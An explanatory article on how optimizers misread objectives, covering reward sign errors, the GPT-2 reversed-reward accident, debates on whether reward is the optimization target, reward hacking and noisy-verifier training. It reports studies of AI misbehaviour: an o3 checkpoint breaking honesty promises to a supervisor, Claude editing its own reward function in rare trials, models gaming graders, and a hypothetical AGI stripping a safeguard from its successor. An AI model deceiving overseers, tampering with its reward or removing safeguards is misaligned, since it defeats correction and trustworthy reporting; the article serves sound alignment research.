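# When an optimizer misreads the direction or meaning of its objective

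## What it means to misread an objective

An optimizer is anything that searches for options that score well on some measure. It can be an algorithm, a trained model, a person or a company. Its objective is the measure its author wants it to raise or lower. Much of the writing on how optimizers go wrong is about bad objectives. But an optimizer can also misread a sound objective, either by moving the measure in the wrong direction or by mistaking what the measure counts.

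Suppose a call centre installs a tool that can change shifts, queue settings and recorded messages, and a manager tells it only that "the metric is abandonment, now 12%." The manager wants fewer callers to give up waiting, but hasn't said whether 12% is too high or too low, or who is abandoning whom. The tool could get the direction wrong, treat the figure as a score to raise, and cut the evening shift until 20% of callers hang up. Or it could get the referent wrong, which is the thing in the world that a term in the objective stands for. It might take "abandonment" to mean calls that staff close before the caller has finished, and spend a month coaching staff to stay on the line while people in the queue keep hanging up.

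Someone who runs call centres would probably make neither mistake. *How to Measure Call Abandon Rate*, a guide for such people from Call Centre Helper, defines the rate as the percentage of callers who hang up before reaching an agent. It rates 2% as good and anything above 5% as a problem, so lower is better and 12% is bad. It classes calls that the centre cuts off on purpose separately, as "missed calls".

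Still, the meaning of "abandoned" varies. The same guide's formula subtracts calls handled from calls offered, then divides by calls offered. Applied literally, it counts a call that the centre cut off as abandoned, because that call was offered but never handled. In telemarketing, it is the company that abandons the call. *Who Must Comply with the Amended TSR?*, the US Federal Trade Commission's guide to its telemarketing rule, says an outbound call is "abandoned" if a person answers and the telemarketer does not connect them to a sales representative within two seconds of their greeting. The mistake would be understandable in a tool trained mostly on telemarketing rules.

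### Rewards, costs and policies

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns positive reward for moving a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. The robot learns a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.

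Engineers also write objectives as quantities to minimize, called costs or losses. In machine learning, the loss usually measures a model's error on its training data. Dive into Deep Learning's *Optimization and Deep Learning* explains that most optimization algorithms minimize by convention, and that flipping the objective's sign lets them maximize instead. For example, minimizing abandonment as a cost is the same as maximizing minus abandonment as a reward.

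The bookkeeping is simple, but it has to be consistent. *Stochastic Dynamics on Persistence Diagram Space via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on an unrelated mathematical problem, spells it out. Write $J_t$ for the cost at step $t$, and pay the agent the improvement at each step:

$$r_t = J_t - J_{t+1}$$

If the abandonment rate falls from 12 to 11, the agent earns +1. When the rewards are summed, the intermediate rates cancel, leaving $J_0 - J_T$, the starting rate minus the final rate. (The cancellation is not exact if later rewards count for less than earlier ones.) Since the starting rate is fixed, the agent earns the most by making the final rate as low as possible. If the subtraction is reversed, every reward changes sign, and the agent earns the most by making the final rate of callers hanging up as high as possible.

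### How the objective gets to the optimizer

An objective can arrive as a number, as evidence or as text, and "misreading" means something different in each case.

When it arrives as a number, an update rule uses it directly. In the simplest policy-gradient methods, a standard family of reinforcement-learning algorithms, the rule is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, R \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

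Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the probability it gives to action $a$ in situation $s$, $R$ for the reward and $\alpha$ for the step size. A positive $R$ makes the action more likely next time and a negative one makes it less likely. The update uses only the value of $R$, not what $R$ was meant to measure. If $R$ is the abandonment rate instead of its negative, training improves staffing on thin evening shifts only by accident. The misreading lies in the system as built, often in the connection between two parts that are each correct on their own terms, such as a function that returns a cost and a training loop that maximizes whatever it receives. A sign error of this sort at OpenAI once trained a version of GPT-2 towards the text its human raters liked least.

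Often nobody can write the measure down, so developers infer it from human judgments. They train a reward model on those judgments to score outputs, and use its scores as the reward. In the call centre, managers might compare pairs of daily logs and mark the better day. A misreading then occurs when the reward model learns the wrong measure from sound judgments. If the better days all happened to be quiet, the reward model may learn to give high scores for low call volume, and the tool will learn to discourage people from ringing. A script that swaps the "better" and "worse" columns would cause a cruder misreading.

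"Misreading" has its everyday sense when the objective is given as text. A language-model agent, which is a model trained to produce text that also uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, receives the manager's sentence as written. It has to work out the direction and the referent from its general knowledge and the context it has. If it gets them wrong, the mistake may appear in its written plan, where a person could catch it.

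A single system's objective may pass through several steps. Developers fit a reward model to human judgments, feed its scores into an update rule, and give the finished agent to a manager who types an instruction. The objective can get reversed at any of these steps, even if the previous ones were done correctly.

### Does a trained agent read its reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" trained with policy-gradient methods. The reward arrives after the agent has acted, and the algorithm then adjusts the network so that whatever led to the reward becomes more likely in similar situations. Turner argued that it is therefore a mistake to picture such an agent as having the reward in view and misinterpreting it, as talk of "misreading" a reward suggests.

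The essay's main example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a can. While the robot tidies, its computations concern trash, so training strengthens those computations. Later the robot may discover that the button produces reward. Turner argued that it still has no motive to seize the button, because training has never strengthened a thought about pressing it. A robot that cares about tidying could also foresee that pressing the button would make it care about something else.

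Turner argued that selecting for agents that get a lot of reward need not produce agents that pursue reward, because training selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward. If the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects exactly as much as reaching the goal. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce animals that pursue it.

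On this account, an agent trained with a reversed sign has not misread its objective. It does the wrong thing because training shaped it to do so.

In the comments under the essay, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected that once a system understands the world well, it will do better by choosing actions it expects to bring reward than by merely trying to complete the task, so training should favour pursuing reward. Steve Byrnes replied that much depends on what happens early in training. If reward and task completion coincide in the first examples, the agent may come to want either one, and an agent that already wants task completion may steer away from experiences that would change that goal. Christiano thought this argument needed reward and task completion to match perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition. Chris van Merwijk suspected that part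 of the dispute was about wording, since everyone agreed that reward works by reinforcing computations, and refusing to call it an "objective" added no claim about the mechanism.

Van Merwijk's point gives one reason to keep the word "misreading". Training is itself a search, and it has a direction whatever goal the agent ends up with. When the sign of the objective is wrong, the training system, including its code, is the optimizer that has the objective backwards, and "misreading" in this sense doesn't require a mind.

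Another reason is that language models can hold beliefs about how they are graded. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took checkpoints from the reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor. The late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

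The two copies held opposite beliefs about the grader, so at least one of them was wrong and still acted on its belief. That copy misread the reward in close to the everyday sense of the word. Such misreadings also seem to occur without anyone deliberately introducing them. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) studies models whose reasoning about how they are graded increased over training. Højmark and colleagues cite it as evidence that current models are sometimes mistaken about whether a grader is present or what it rewards.

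None of this quite refutes Turner, who defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that would reliably choose reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. The promise experiment did not offer that choice. In a later essay, *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner pointed to an Anthropic experiment in which Claude altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. But Turner also conceded a point not appreciated in 2022, that language models already have a concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward. For a simple game-playing agent, then, the misreading is best located in the system as built. For a language model, it may be in the system as built, in the model's beliefs, or in both.

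### Failures that look like misreading

A call-centre tool can disappoint its manager in several ways that resemble one another from outside. The cases below are invented.

| What happens | Where the fault lies | Name |
|---|---|---|
| The tool hears that the metric is abandonment and thins out the evening shift so that more callers give up. | It took a sound objective the wrong way round. | Misreading |
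| The manager wants callers' problems solved but asks only for low abandonment. Staff pick up within seconds and rush everyone off the phone. | The objective as given was not what the manager wanted. | Misspecification |
| The tool has a receptionist answer every call and pass the caller to a second queue that the statistics ignore. | It found a way to score well without doing the job. | Reward hacking |
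| The tool trained at a centre where extra staff always cut abandonment. At a new centre, where callers give up in a confusing phone menu, it keeps adding staff. | It learned a goal that matched the objective only in training. | Goal misgeneralization |
| The tool's log correctly states that the rate should fall. It cuts staff anyway, to save on wages. | It understood the objective and pursued something else. | Disobedience |

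Misspecification is the oldest of these worries. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines it as a failure of the proxy reward used in training to rank outcomes in the same order as the true objective. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, illustrates it with King Midas, who wishes for everything he touches to turn to gold. The genie understands the wish correctly and grants exactly what he asked for.

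Reward hacking is when an optimizer exploits such a gap. Under a 2022 definition that *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) reports, a proxy is hackable if, for some pair of policies, it ranks the truly worse one strictly higher. Suppose hiring two people brings abandonment down to 5% and gets 95 callers in 100 to someone who can help, while the receptionist trick brings it down to 1% but gets only 88 to someone who can help. The trick is worse for callers but scores better on the measure. Real centres use it, and Call Centre Helper lists it as one of the two most common fiddles. To use the trick, the tool has to have correctly read what the measure counts and which way it should go, so a successful hack is usually evidence against a misreading.

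The term "reward hacking" is ambiguous in another way. The LessWrong post *Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes behaviour that a faulty reward reinforced in training from cheating on a task given in words. An agent can cheat on such a task even if no faulty reward taught it to.

Goal misgeneralization is closer to misreading. In the standard example, which Højmark and colleagues cite, a game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin and learned to run to the right, where the coin had been. The reward was sound and reached the update rule with the right sign. Unlike an agent trained on a reversed objective, this one did well throughout training, and the error appeared only when conditions changed. The distinction between misgeneralization and misreading is less clear when a system has to infer its objective from evidence. A reward model that treated quiet days as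 good days made much the same mistake as the agent that ran right, and the mistake could be called by either name.

The border between misreading an objective and misspecifying it is also open to dispute. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, count a goal as misspecified when it has several interpretations and the AI may pursue one that people did not intend. By that standard, the manager's remark about 12% is misspecified and the tool is not at fault. A fairer test is how a competent reader with the same context would have understood the remark. If the tool's context shows that the centre takes incoming calls, the tool is at fault, because hardly anyone in the trade would think 12% too low. If the centre also makes sales calls, competent readers could disagree about which kind of abandonment the manager meant, and the manager should have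 been more specific.

An optimizer can understand its objective and still not act on it, so disobedience can produce exactly the same rota as a misreading. One way to distinguish them is to tell the tool plainly that lower is better and that the figure counts callers who hang up in the queue. If the tool had misread the objective but would otherwise follow it, it should restore the evening shift. If it was saving on wages, it already had this information, so the correction gives it no new reason to restore the shift.

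## How an objective gets reversed and what the optimizer does then

An optimizer uses its objective to put options in order. Suppose the call-centre tool is choosing among three rotas, under which 5%, 12% or 20% of callers would hang up. It picks the 5% rota whether it minimizes this rate, $f$, or maximizes $-f$. More generally, replace $f$ with

$$g(x) = a f(x) + b$$

If $a$ is positive, $g$ ranks every pair of options the way $f$ does. For example, writing 5% as 0.05 multiplies every rate by 0.01, and the same rota still ranks first. If $a$ is negative, $g$ reverses the ranking of every pair. The optimizer then searches just as hard for the worst option, and a better optimizer will find a worse one.

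Other changes keep the order of definite outcomes but can change the order of averages. Squaring the rates of lost callers, for example, still ranks 5% ahead of 12%. But a rota that alternates daily between losing 2% and 16% of callers has a lower average rate than one that loses 10% every day (9% against 10%), and a higher average square (130 against 100). Reinforcement learning works with average reward, so squaring a penalty can change which policy scores best even though individual outcomes stay in the same order.

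Programmers make sign errors, and so do language models that write optimization code. Two sign errors can cancel out, so a system that contains both may work well until someone corrects only one of them and the system starts optimizing in the wrong direction.

### A wrong sign on one term

Most objectives add several terms together, and a mistake may affect only one of them. Suppose the call centre wants to minimise both the wage bill and the percentage of callers who hang up, and scores each rota as minus the sum of the two. The tool picks the rota with the highest score.

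| Rota | Callers lost (%) | Wages | Intended score | Everything reversed | Only wages reversed | Only callers reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well staffed | 5 | 9 | **−14** | 14 | 4 | −4 |
| Thin | 20 | 2 | −22 | 22 | −18 | **18** |
| Overstaffed | 4 | 20 | −24 | 24 | **16** | −16 |
| Many staff at the wrong hours | 30 | 20 | −50 | **50** | −10 | 10 |

Reversing the whole objective selects the worst rota overall, while reversing one term selects a rota that is bad in that respect and fine in the other. If only wages are reversed, the chosen rota loses fewer callers than the correct one would, so a manager who watches only the phones would be pleased with the tool.

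The damage also depends on how large the faulty term is. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026) describes a classroom exercise in which an agent moves around a grid that contains a pit, and students make the reward for falling in positive. At +20, heading for the pit is the best policy. At +5 it is still a mistake, but an agent that hasn't trained for long enough makes it anyway. The two agents look the same, so students tell them apart by computing the best policy for the altered reward and comparing it with what the agent does. The tool's developers say they first mistook the +5 agent for a reward hacker.

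An objective may also have the wrong sign only on features that ordinary options lack. A toy problem in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) has eight actions, and the learned reward agrees exactly with the true reward on six of them. The other two have features that the true reward weights at −0.1 and the learned reward at +0.4, an error that checking only the first six would not reveal. The learned reward ranks these two actions highest, although their true reward is below average.

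### OpenAI's GPT-2 accident

The best-known reversal happened at OpenAI in 2019, while researchers were training the language model GPT-2 to continue passages from novels in a cheerful tone. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes the method. Labellers read an excerpt with four possible continuations and chose the most "positive and happy". The researchers trained a reward model on these choices, then used reinforcement learning to make GPT-2 write continuations that scored well.

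A code refactor, a rewrite meant to leave a program's behaviour unchanged, flipped the sign of the reward. The instructions had told labellers to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful. GPT-2 soon wrote nothing but sexually explicit text, however innocent the excerpt it was given. The researchers were asleep while it trained and found the problem only after the run had finished.

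OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), a post published with the paper, gives the same account and suggests the same remedy, a version of the Andon cord that Toyota's factory workers can pull to stop the assembly line. With such a mechanism, any labeller who saw what the model was producing could have halted the training.

The account is one paragraph long and includes no code or samples from the faulty run. It mentions "very low ratings", although labellers in the published experiments only picked a favourite. In an earlier version of the project, labellers gave ratings from 1 to 10, so the accident may date from then.

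### Why the text stayed fluent

Reversing a reward should usually ruin a language model's English as well as its manners, and Ziegler and colleagues were surprised that it didn't. The explanation lies in the form of their reward:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the excerpt, $y$ is the continuation and $r$ is the reward model's score. The original GPT-2 gives the continuation probability $\rho(y \mid x)$, and the model in training gives it $\pi(y \mid x)$. The logarithm of $\pi/\rho$, averaged over the outputs of the model in training, is the KL divergence, which measures how far that model has drifted from the original. Subtracting the logarithm penalizes drift, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. This KL penalty keeps the text natural, because the original GPT-2 writes fairly natural English.

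With two terms there are four combinations of signs.

| What training maximizes | What it favours | Likely text |
|---|---|---|
| $r - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ | High scores, close to GPT-2 | Fluent and cheerful |
| $-r - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ | Low scores, close to GPT-2 | Fluent and offensive |
| $-r + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ | Low scores, far from GPT-2 | Gibberish |
| $r + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ | High scores, far from GPT-2 | Gibberish |

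When the KL term is a penalty, the best policy is a reweighted version of the original model:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{\pm r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The plus sign applies to training as intended and the minus sign to training with $r$ reversed. In both cases, a continuation that GPT-2 would almost never have generated stays rare unless its score is extreme.

When the KL term is a bonus, the best policy makes no such compromise and puts all its probability on the single continuation with the highest value of $\pm r + \beta \log(1/\rho)$. GPT-2 chooses from 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words), and each continuation was 24 tokens long, so the least likely one must have a $\log(1/\rho)$ of at least $24 \times \ln 50{,}257$, or about 260. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the value that Ziegler and colleagues used in one of their summarization tasks, this adds at least about 26 points. They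 had scaled $r$ to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on GPT-2's own text, so the scores of ordinary continuations differ by only a few points, much less than the bonus for being improbable.

Removing the penalty is enough to spoil the text, even when the reward is not reversed. Without the penalty, their model wrote strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

The accident must have produced the combination $-r - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$, and the paper's wording fits this if "the reward" means the whole of $R$. Ziegler and colleagues wrote that a flipped reward normally leads to gibberish, but that this bug had also reversed the KL penalty. Flipping the whole of $R$ gives $-r + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$, which produces gibberish, and flipping the KL term again restores the penalty. If "the reward" meant only $r$, their sentence would make no sense, because flipping $r$ alone would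 give fluent, offensive text and flipping the KL term as well would give gibberish.

*The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, a video script by Jai with input from someone who posts as Writer, suggests how one slip could do all this. Perhaps somebody deleted a minus sign in a piece of code that the program used twice, once to compute the KL term and again to compute the total:

$$r - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} \;\rightarrow\; r + \beta\,\mathrm{KL} \;\rightarrow\; -(r + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}) = -r - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

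The KL term flips twice and $r$ flips once. This is a plausible guess, but as Jai and Writer note, OpenAI has never published the details.

A small example shows how much the sign of $r$ matters. Suppose GPT-2 can write three continuations, and set $\beta = 1$.

| Continuation | Original probability | Score $r$ | Trained as intended | Trained with $r$ reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.7 | 0 | 31.9% | 47.8% |
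| Good | 0.2 | +2 | 67.4% | 1.8% |
| Bad | 0.1 | −2 | 0.6% | 50.4% |

Under the intended reward, the weights are 0.7, $0.2e^{2}$ and $0.1e^{-2}$, and dividing each by their total gives the percentages. Reversing the reward makes the bad continuation about 80 times more common. Weakening the penalty to $\beta = 0.5$ then raises its share to 89%.

The example can also include a string of gibberish with an original probability of one in a million and a score of 0. While the KL term is a penalty, the string's probability stays at about one in a million. If the whole reward is negated, including the KL term, the string is worth $\ln 1{,}000{,}000$, or 13.8, compared with 4.3 for the bad continuation, and the best policy writes only the gibberish.

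In this example the reversed model still writes neutral text almost half the time, whereas GPT-2 wrote only explicit text. The difference could be that GPT-2's training allowed more drift from the original model. In the published sentiment runs, the researchers adjusted $\beta$ automatically to hold the KL divergence near 10. That is enough for a model to write only a type of text that the original wrote once in 22,000 attempts, since $e^{10}$ is about 22,000. If the faulty run had a similar setting, the penalty would have let the model fixate on one subject while still writing in sentences.

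The wrong sign didn't cause the fixation. Dharna and colleagues recount how Paul Christiano's team at OpenAI trained a GPT model too hard on a correctly signed positive-sentiment reward, until every story turned into a wedding party. Christiano thought the sentiment model was more confident about weddings than about other happy events. Explicit text may have had the same role in the reversed run, because the instructions listed it as something to mark down.

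Ziegler and colleagues called the output "maximally bad", which here means worst by the standard the labellers had taught the reward model. Jai and Writer make the same point, and add that the labellers may have made the output worse. If they were still rating outputs during the run, each honest low rating would have taught the reward model more about what they disliked, giving the reversed training a clearer target.

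### When a constant changes the behaviour

Adding the constant $b$ to every rota's score did not change their ranking, because each rota received it once. In reinforcement learning, an agent may collect a reward at every step, so adding a constant $c$ to each reward adds $cT$ to the total for an episode of $T$ steps. This doesn't change which behavior scores best if all episodes have the same length. But if the agent can affect when an episode ends, a positive $c$ rewards it for prolonging the episode, and a negative $c$ rewards it for ending the episode sooner.

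A robot that loses a point for every second until it puts a mug in the sink will hurry. If we add two points to every second's reward, the robot gains a point for each second it delays, so it does best by holding the mug over the sink forever. This happens even though the added points don't change how actions rank by immediate reward.

In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) found this fault in adversarial imitation learning, a way of teaching an agent to copy an expert. A network called the discriminator estimates the probability $D$ that a given step came from the expert, and the agent's reward is computed from $D$. Two common reward formulas were $-\log(1-D)$, which is never negative, and $\log D$, which is never positive. Both rise with $D$, so they rank steps in the same order. But the rewards stop when an episode ends, which amounts to receiving zero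 from then on. Compared with continuing, ending the episode is therefore worse for the agent when rewards are positive and better when they are negative.

Their example has a starting state, a middle state and a goal. The expert walks straight through. Under the positive formula, the step to the middle earns about 0.3 and the step to the goal about 0.477, while stepping backwards earns nothing, since the expert never does it. Each reward counts for 1% less than it would have one step earlier. The direct route is worth

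$$0.3 + 0.99 \times 0.477 \approx 0.77$$

An agent that goes back to the start once before finishing collects the first reward twice:

$$0.3 + 0 + 0.98 \times 0.3 + 0.97 \times 0.477 \approx 1.06$$

Delaying yields more reward than taking the direct route. The direct route would yield more only if the reward for the first step were less than about 2% of the reward for the last.

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, call the pull towards staying in an episode survival bias and the pull towards ending it termination bias. They showed that survival bias can arise even with a perfect discriminator, which gives a reward of $R$ for each expert step and nothing for any other. An agent can follow the expert until just before the end, then alternate between wrong steps and right ones forever. If rewards are discounted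 by a factor of $\gamma$ per step, this earns more than finishing whenever $\gamma > 1 - \gamma^2$. That holds for any $\gamma$ above about 0.62, and typical values are close to 1.

Termination bias does most harm when an agent can end an episode quickly by failing. In one of Jena and colleagues' test worlds, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red door counts as success. Agents with all-negative rewards learned poor policies in worlds with wrong exits like these. In simpler worlds, where the goal was the only exit, an agent learned to reach it even when the researchers fixed $D$ at 0.5, which made the penalty the same at every step, regardless of the expert's behaviour. Reaching the goal in these simpler worlds is therefore not evidence that an agent has learned from the expert.

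Kostrikov and colleagues learned a reward for the state after the end, instead of leaving it at zero. Jena and colleagues objected that such a reward may not distinguish the right ending from a wrong one, and proposed $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which can be positive or negative. This formula did better in their grid worlds with several exits. But Kostrikov and colleagues had already noted that it gives mostly negative rewards early in training, when the discriminator easily tells a beginner from an expert, so the agent learns to finish early. Jena and colleagues' proof avoids this problem by assuming a perfect discriminator that gives a reward of $R$ or $-R$. In practice, a formula that allows both signs still needs a discriminator that gives sensible values early in training.

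These biases also affect how an agent behaves when its reward is fully reversed. If a robot earns a point for each second it stays upright, negating its reward means it does best by falling over at once. It then stops, which is often much less harmful than seeking out the worst thing it could do. If the reward is negated for the robot that loses a point a second until it delivers the mug, that robot never delivers it.

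### Objectives that contain everything people value

Reversing an objective that counts only paperclips gives a fairly dull goal, a world without paperclips. Reversing an objective that captures everything people care about could be much worse. *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (Yudkowsky, 2017) makes this argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. Let $V$ be a complete and accurate account of human values. A system that maximizes $V$ must be able to recognize what people want most, and it could use the same information to recognize what they would most hate. One wrong sign would make it maximize $-V$ and seek outcomes worse than death. Yudkowsky calls the danger of such outcomes hyperexistential risk, and argues that designers should stay well away from any system that a single error could cause to seek them.

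One safeguard is to give the system the objective $U = V + W$, where $W$ makes some harmless event count as the worst possible outcome. Yudkowsky's example is the existence of a piece of paper with a meaningless code written on it. If the sign of $U$ flipped, the system would fill the universe with these papers instead of bringing about what people fear most. But Yudkowsky thought that an AGI able to design its own successor would remove the safeguard, because the papers are a threat only under $W$ and it could eliminate that threat by leaving $W$ out of the successor's objective. A better choice might be an event that would happen occasionally anyway, with a weight small enough that the system spends little effort on preventing it.

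Yudkowsky preferred to leave the dangerous information out of early systems, which would carry out limited tasks and avoid side effects that their operators hadn't approved. If people had to label outcomes for such a system, they could give death and fates worse than death the same label, "bad". A reversed system might still kill everyone, but it would have no description of anything worse to aim for. The GPT-2 accident illustrates the concern on a small scale, since the labelling instructions had singled out the type of text that the reversed model then produced.

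Two readers raised objections on Arbital, the website that hosted the essay. One pointed out that a system with a single label for death and everything worse would be indifferent if it had to choose between them, or if a severely ill person begged to die. The other doubted that anyone could teach a machine what people value without also teaching it what they don't, because valuing something means preferring it to an alternative. Yudkowsky's proposal partly avoids this objection because early systems would learn much less about values, but that would also make them less able to make humane choices in situations nobody foresaw.

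A catastrophe of this type is also unlikely because developers would have to describe human values accurately, build a powerful optimizer, and then make a sign error in exactly the wrong place. Of the three faulty combinations of signs in GPT-2's reward, only one produced fluent, offensive text. The harm also depends on how low the objective can go. If an objective counts happy lives and can't fall below zero, an optimizer given its negation would aim for a world with nobody in it, which would be terrible but would not involve torture.

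Developers also have a good chance of catching the error early, because a system trained from scratch on a reversed objective would behave badly while it was still too weak to resist correction, and they would switch it off. This is less reassuring for language models, which learn a great deal about the world before reinforcement learning gives them an objective. GPT-2 could already write English when it was trained on the reversed reward, which is why it learned to write offensive English so quickly. A sign could also flip after a system is in use, when its testers are no longer checking it.

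Anyone who read a few samples would have noticed the GPT-2 reversal. No similar accident seems to have come to light in 2025 or 2026, but researchers have reported errors that were harder to see. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes a mistake in a single line of TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models. The line, part of a correction to the KL term, used one average for the whole sequence instead of a separate value for each token. Every affected run therefore trained on wrong gradients, which determine how the model's parameters change. The loss and reward curves looked normal, and a contributor found the mistake only by comparing the code with a published specification for another model, DeepSeek-V3.

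A reward curve can also hide a reversal. If it plots the number that the faulty code is maximizing, it will rise as training succeeds at the wrong thing. Test scores may not reveal the reversal either. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that certain models got better at mathematics even when the reward was negatively correlated with the right answer.

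## Training on feedback that points the wrong way

In the GPT-2 accident, the reward was backwards for every piece of text. More often, feedback is wrong only some of the time, and a model can still learn a lot from it. The question is how many mistakes it takes before training makes the model worse.

Incorrect feedback is easiest to study in mathematics and programming, where the reward comes from a verifier, a program or model that marks each answer right or wrong. The verifier may reject a right answer because of unusual formatting, or accept a faulty program because no test includes the input that would crash it.

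### The point at which learning reverses

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what such errors do to training. Let TPR be the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and FPR the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If an accepted answer earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0, a right answer earns TPR on average and a wrong answer earns FPR. The difference is a quantity that statisticians call Youden's J:

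$$J = \mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}$$

A perfect verifier has a J of 1 and a coin toss has a J of 0. If J is negative, the verifier is more likely to accept a wrong answer than a right one.

The analysis concerns GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common way of training language models. The model writes a group of answers to one problem. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the rewards. This gives the answer's advantage, which determines how far the update raises or lowers that answer's probability. Subtracting the average removes any reward that right and wrong answers share, so the advantage of right answers is on average $J/\sigma$ higher than that of wrong ones.

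Now let $p$ be the probability that the model answers the problem wrongly, and suppose that one adjustable number $z$ controls it through $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The average update to $z$ is proportional to $-p(1-p)J/\sigma$. A small change in $z$ changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much, which brings in the same factor again. With a learning rate of $\eta$, this gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

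Every other factor on the right-hand side is positive, so the sign of J determines which way the model moves. If J is above 0, wrong answers disappear. At 0 the model drifts without a preferred direction, and below 0 wrong answers take over, which Rad and colleagues call anti-learning. If the model never produces a correct answer, however, $1-p$ is zero and the model learns nothing from any verifier.

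Suppose the verifier is perfect, but a fault flips each of its marks with probability $\varepsilon$. Then TPR is $1-\varepsilon$ and FPR is $\varepsilon$, so

$$J = 1 - 2\varepsilon$$

| Marks flipped | J | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | Learning at full speed |
| 25% | 0.5 | Slower learning |
| 40% | 0.2 | Much slower learning |
| 50% | 0 | Drift |
| 60% | −0.2 | Anti-learning |

When the model gets a problem right half the time, it learns at J times the normal speed, so flipping 40% of the rewards makes learning five times slower. The slowdown gets worse as the model improves, because flips add variance to the rewards and so increase $\sigma$. Once the model is right 90% of the time, the same flip rate makes learning about eight times slower.

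Rad and colleagues concluded that noise changes how fast a model learns but not where it ends up, as long as J is positive. This result assumes unlimited training and no KL penalty. With a penalty, the model settles between its starting accuracy and the extreme the reward favours. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, notes that random errors lower final accuracy when there is a KL penalty or a fixed training budget. "Random" means that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right. The derivation does not cover errors a model can learn to trigger.

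### Experiments with flipped rewards

To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model from Alibaba, to write Python programs. They marked each program using unit tests, then flipped some of the marks at random. They used 10,239 training problems, with eight attempts per problem and no KL penalty, and ran each condition five times. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of 594 problems on the first attempt.

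| J | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The results fall in the predicted order, and the model got worse only when J was negative. But training stopped after 1,410 steps, so the experiment cannot show whether the noisy runs would have caught up with the clean one. The collapse was also surprisingly large. The model gained two or three points when J was 0.3 but lost more than twelve when J was −0.1. Rad and colleagues suspect that a failing model writes longer answers, which the training software cuts off and marks as zero, lowering the effective J further.

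The two conditions with a J of 0.3 gave different results. The division by $\sigma$ is a more likely explanation than the one Rad and colleagues give, which is how fast their equation converges late in training. If they were right, the verifier that never rejects a correct program should have done better, but it did worse. Early in training, when most programs fail, a strict verifier gives few rewards, which makes $\sigma$ small and each reward count for more. If every problem had the average success rate of 12.8%, the equation predicts that the model would at first learn about 2.3 times as fast from the strict verifier. With only eight attempts per problem, the difference would be smaller because many groups would earn no reward.

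In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards for whole questions, so that every wrong answer to an affected question received a reward of 1 and every right answer received 0. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems using PPO, an older method in which a second network estimates the expected reward, and tested it on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. The model's score peaked at 75.85% with clean rewards and reached 72.02% with 40% of questions flipped. At 50% the model did not learn, and Lv and colleagues describe the training as collapsing, which is worse than the drift expected when J is 0.

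Researchers suggested that an answer with the wrong result can still contain reasoning worth reinforcing. To test this, they rewarded a model for phrases such as "First I need to" without checking its answers. Its score peaked at 70.21%, then fell as the model kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space.

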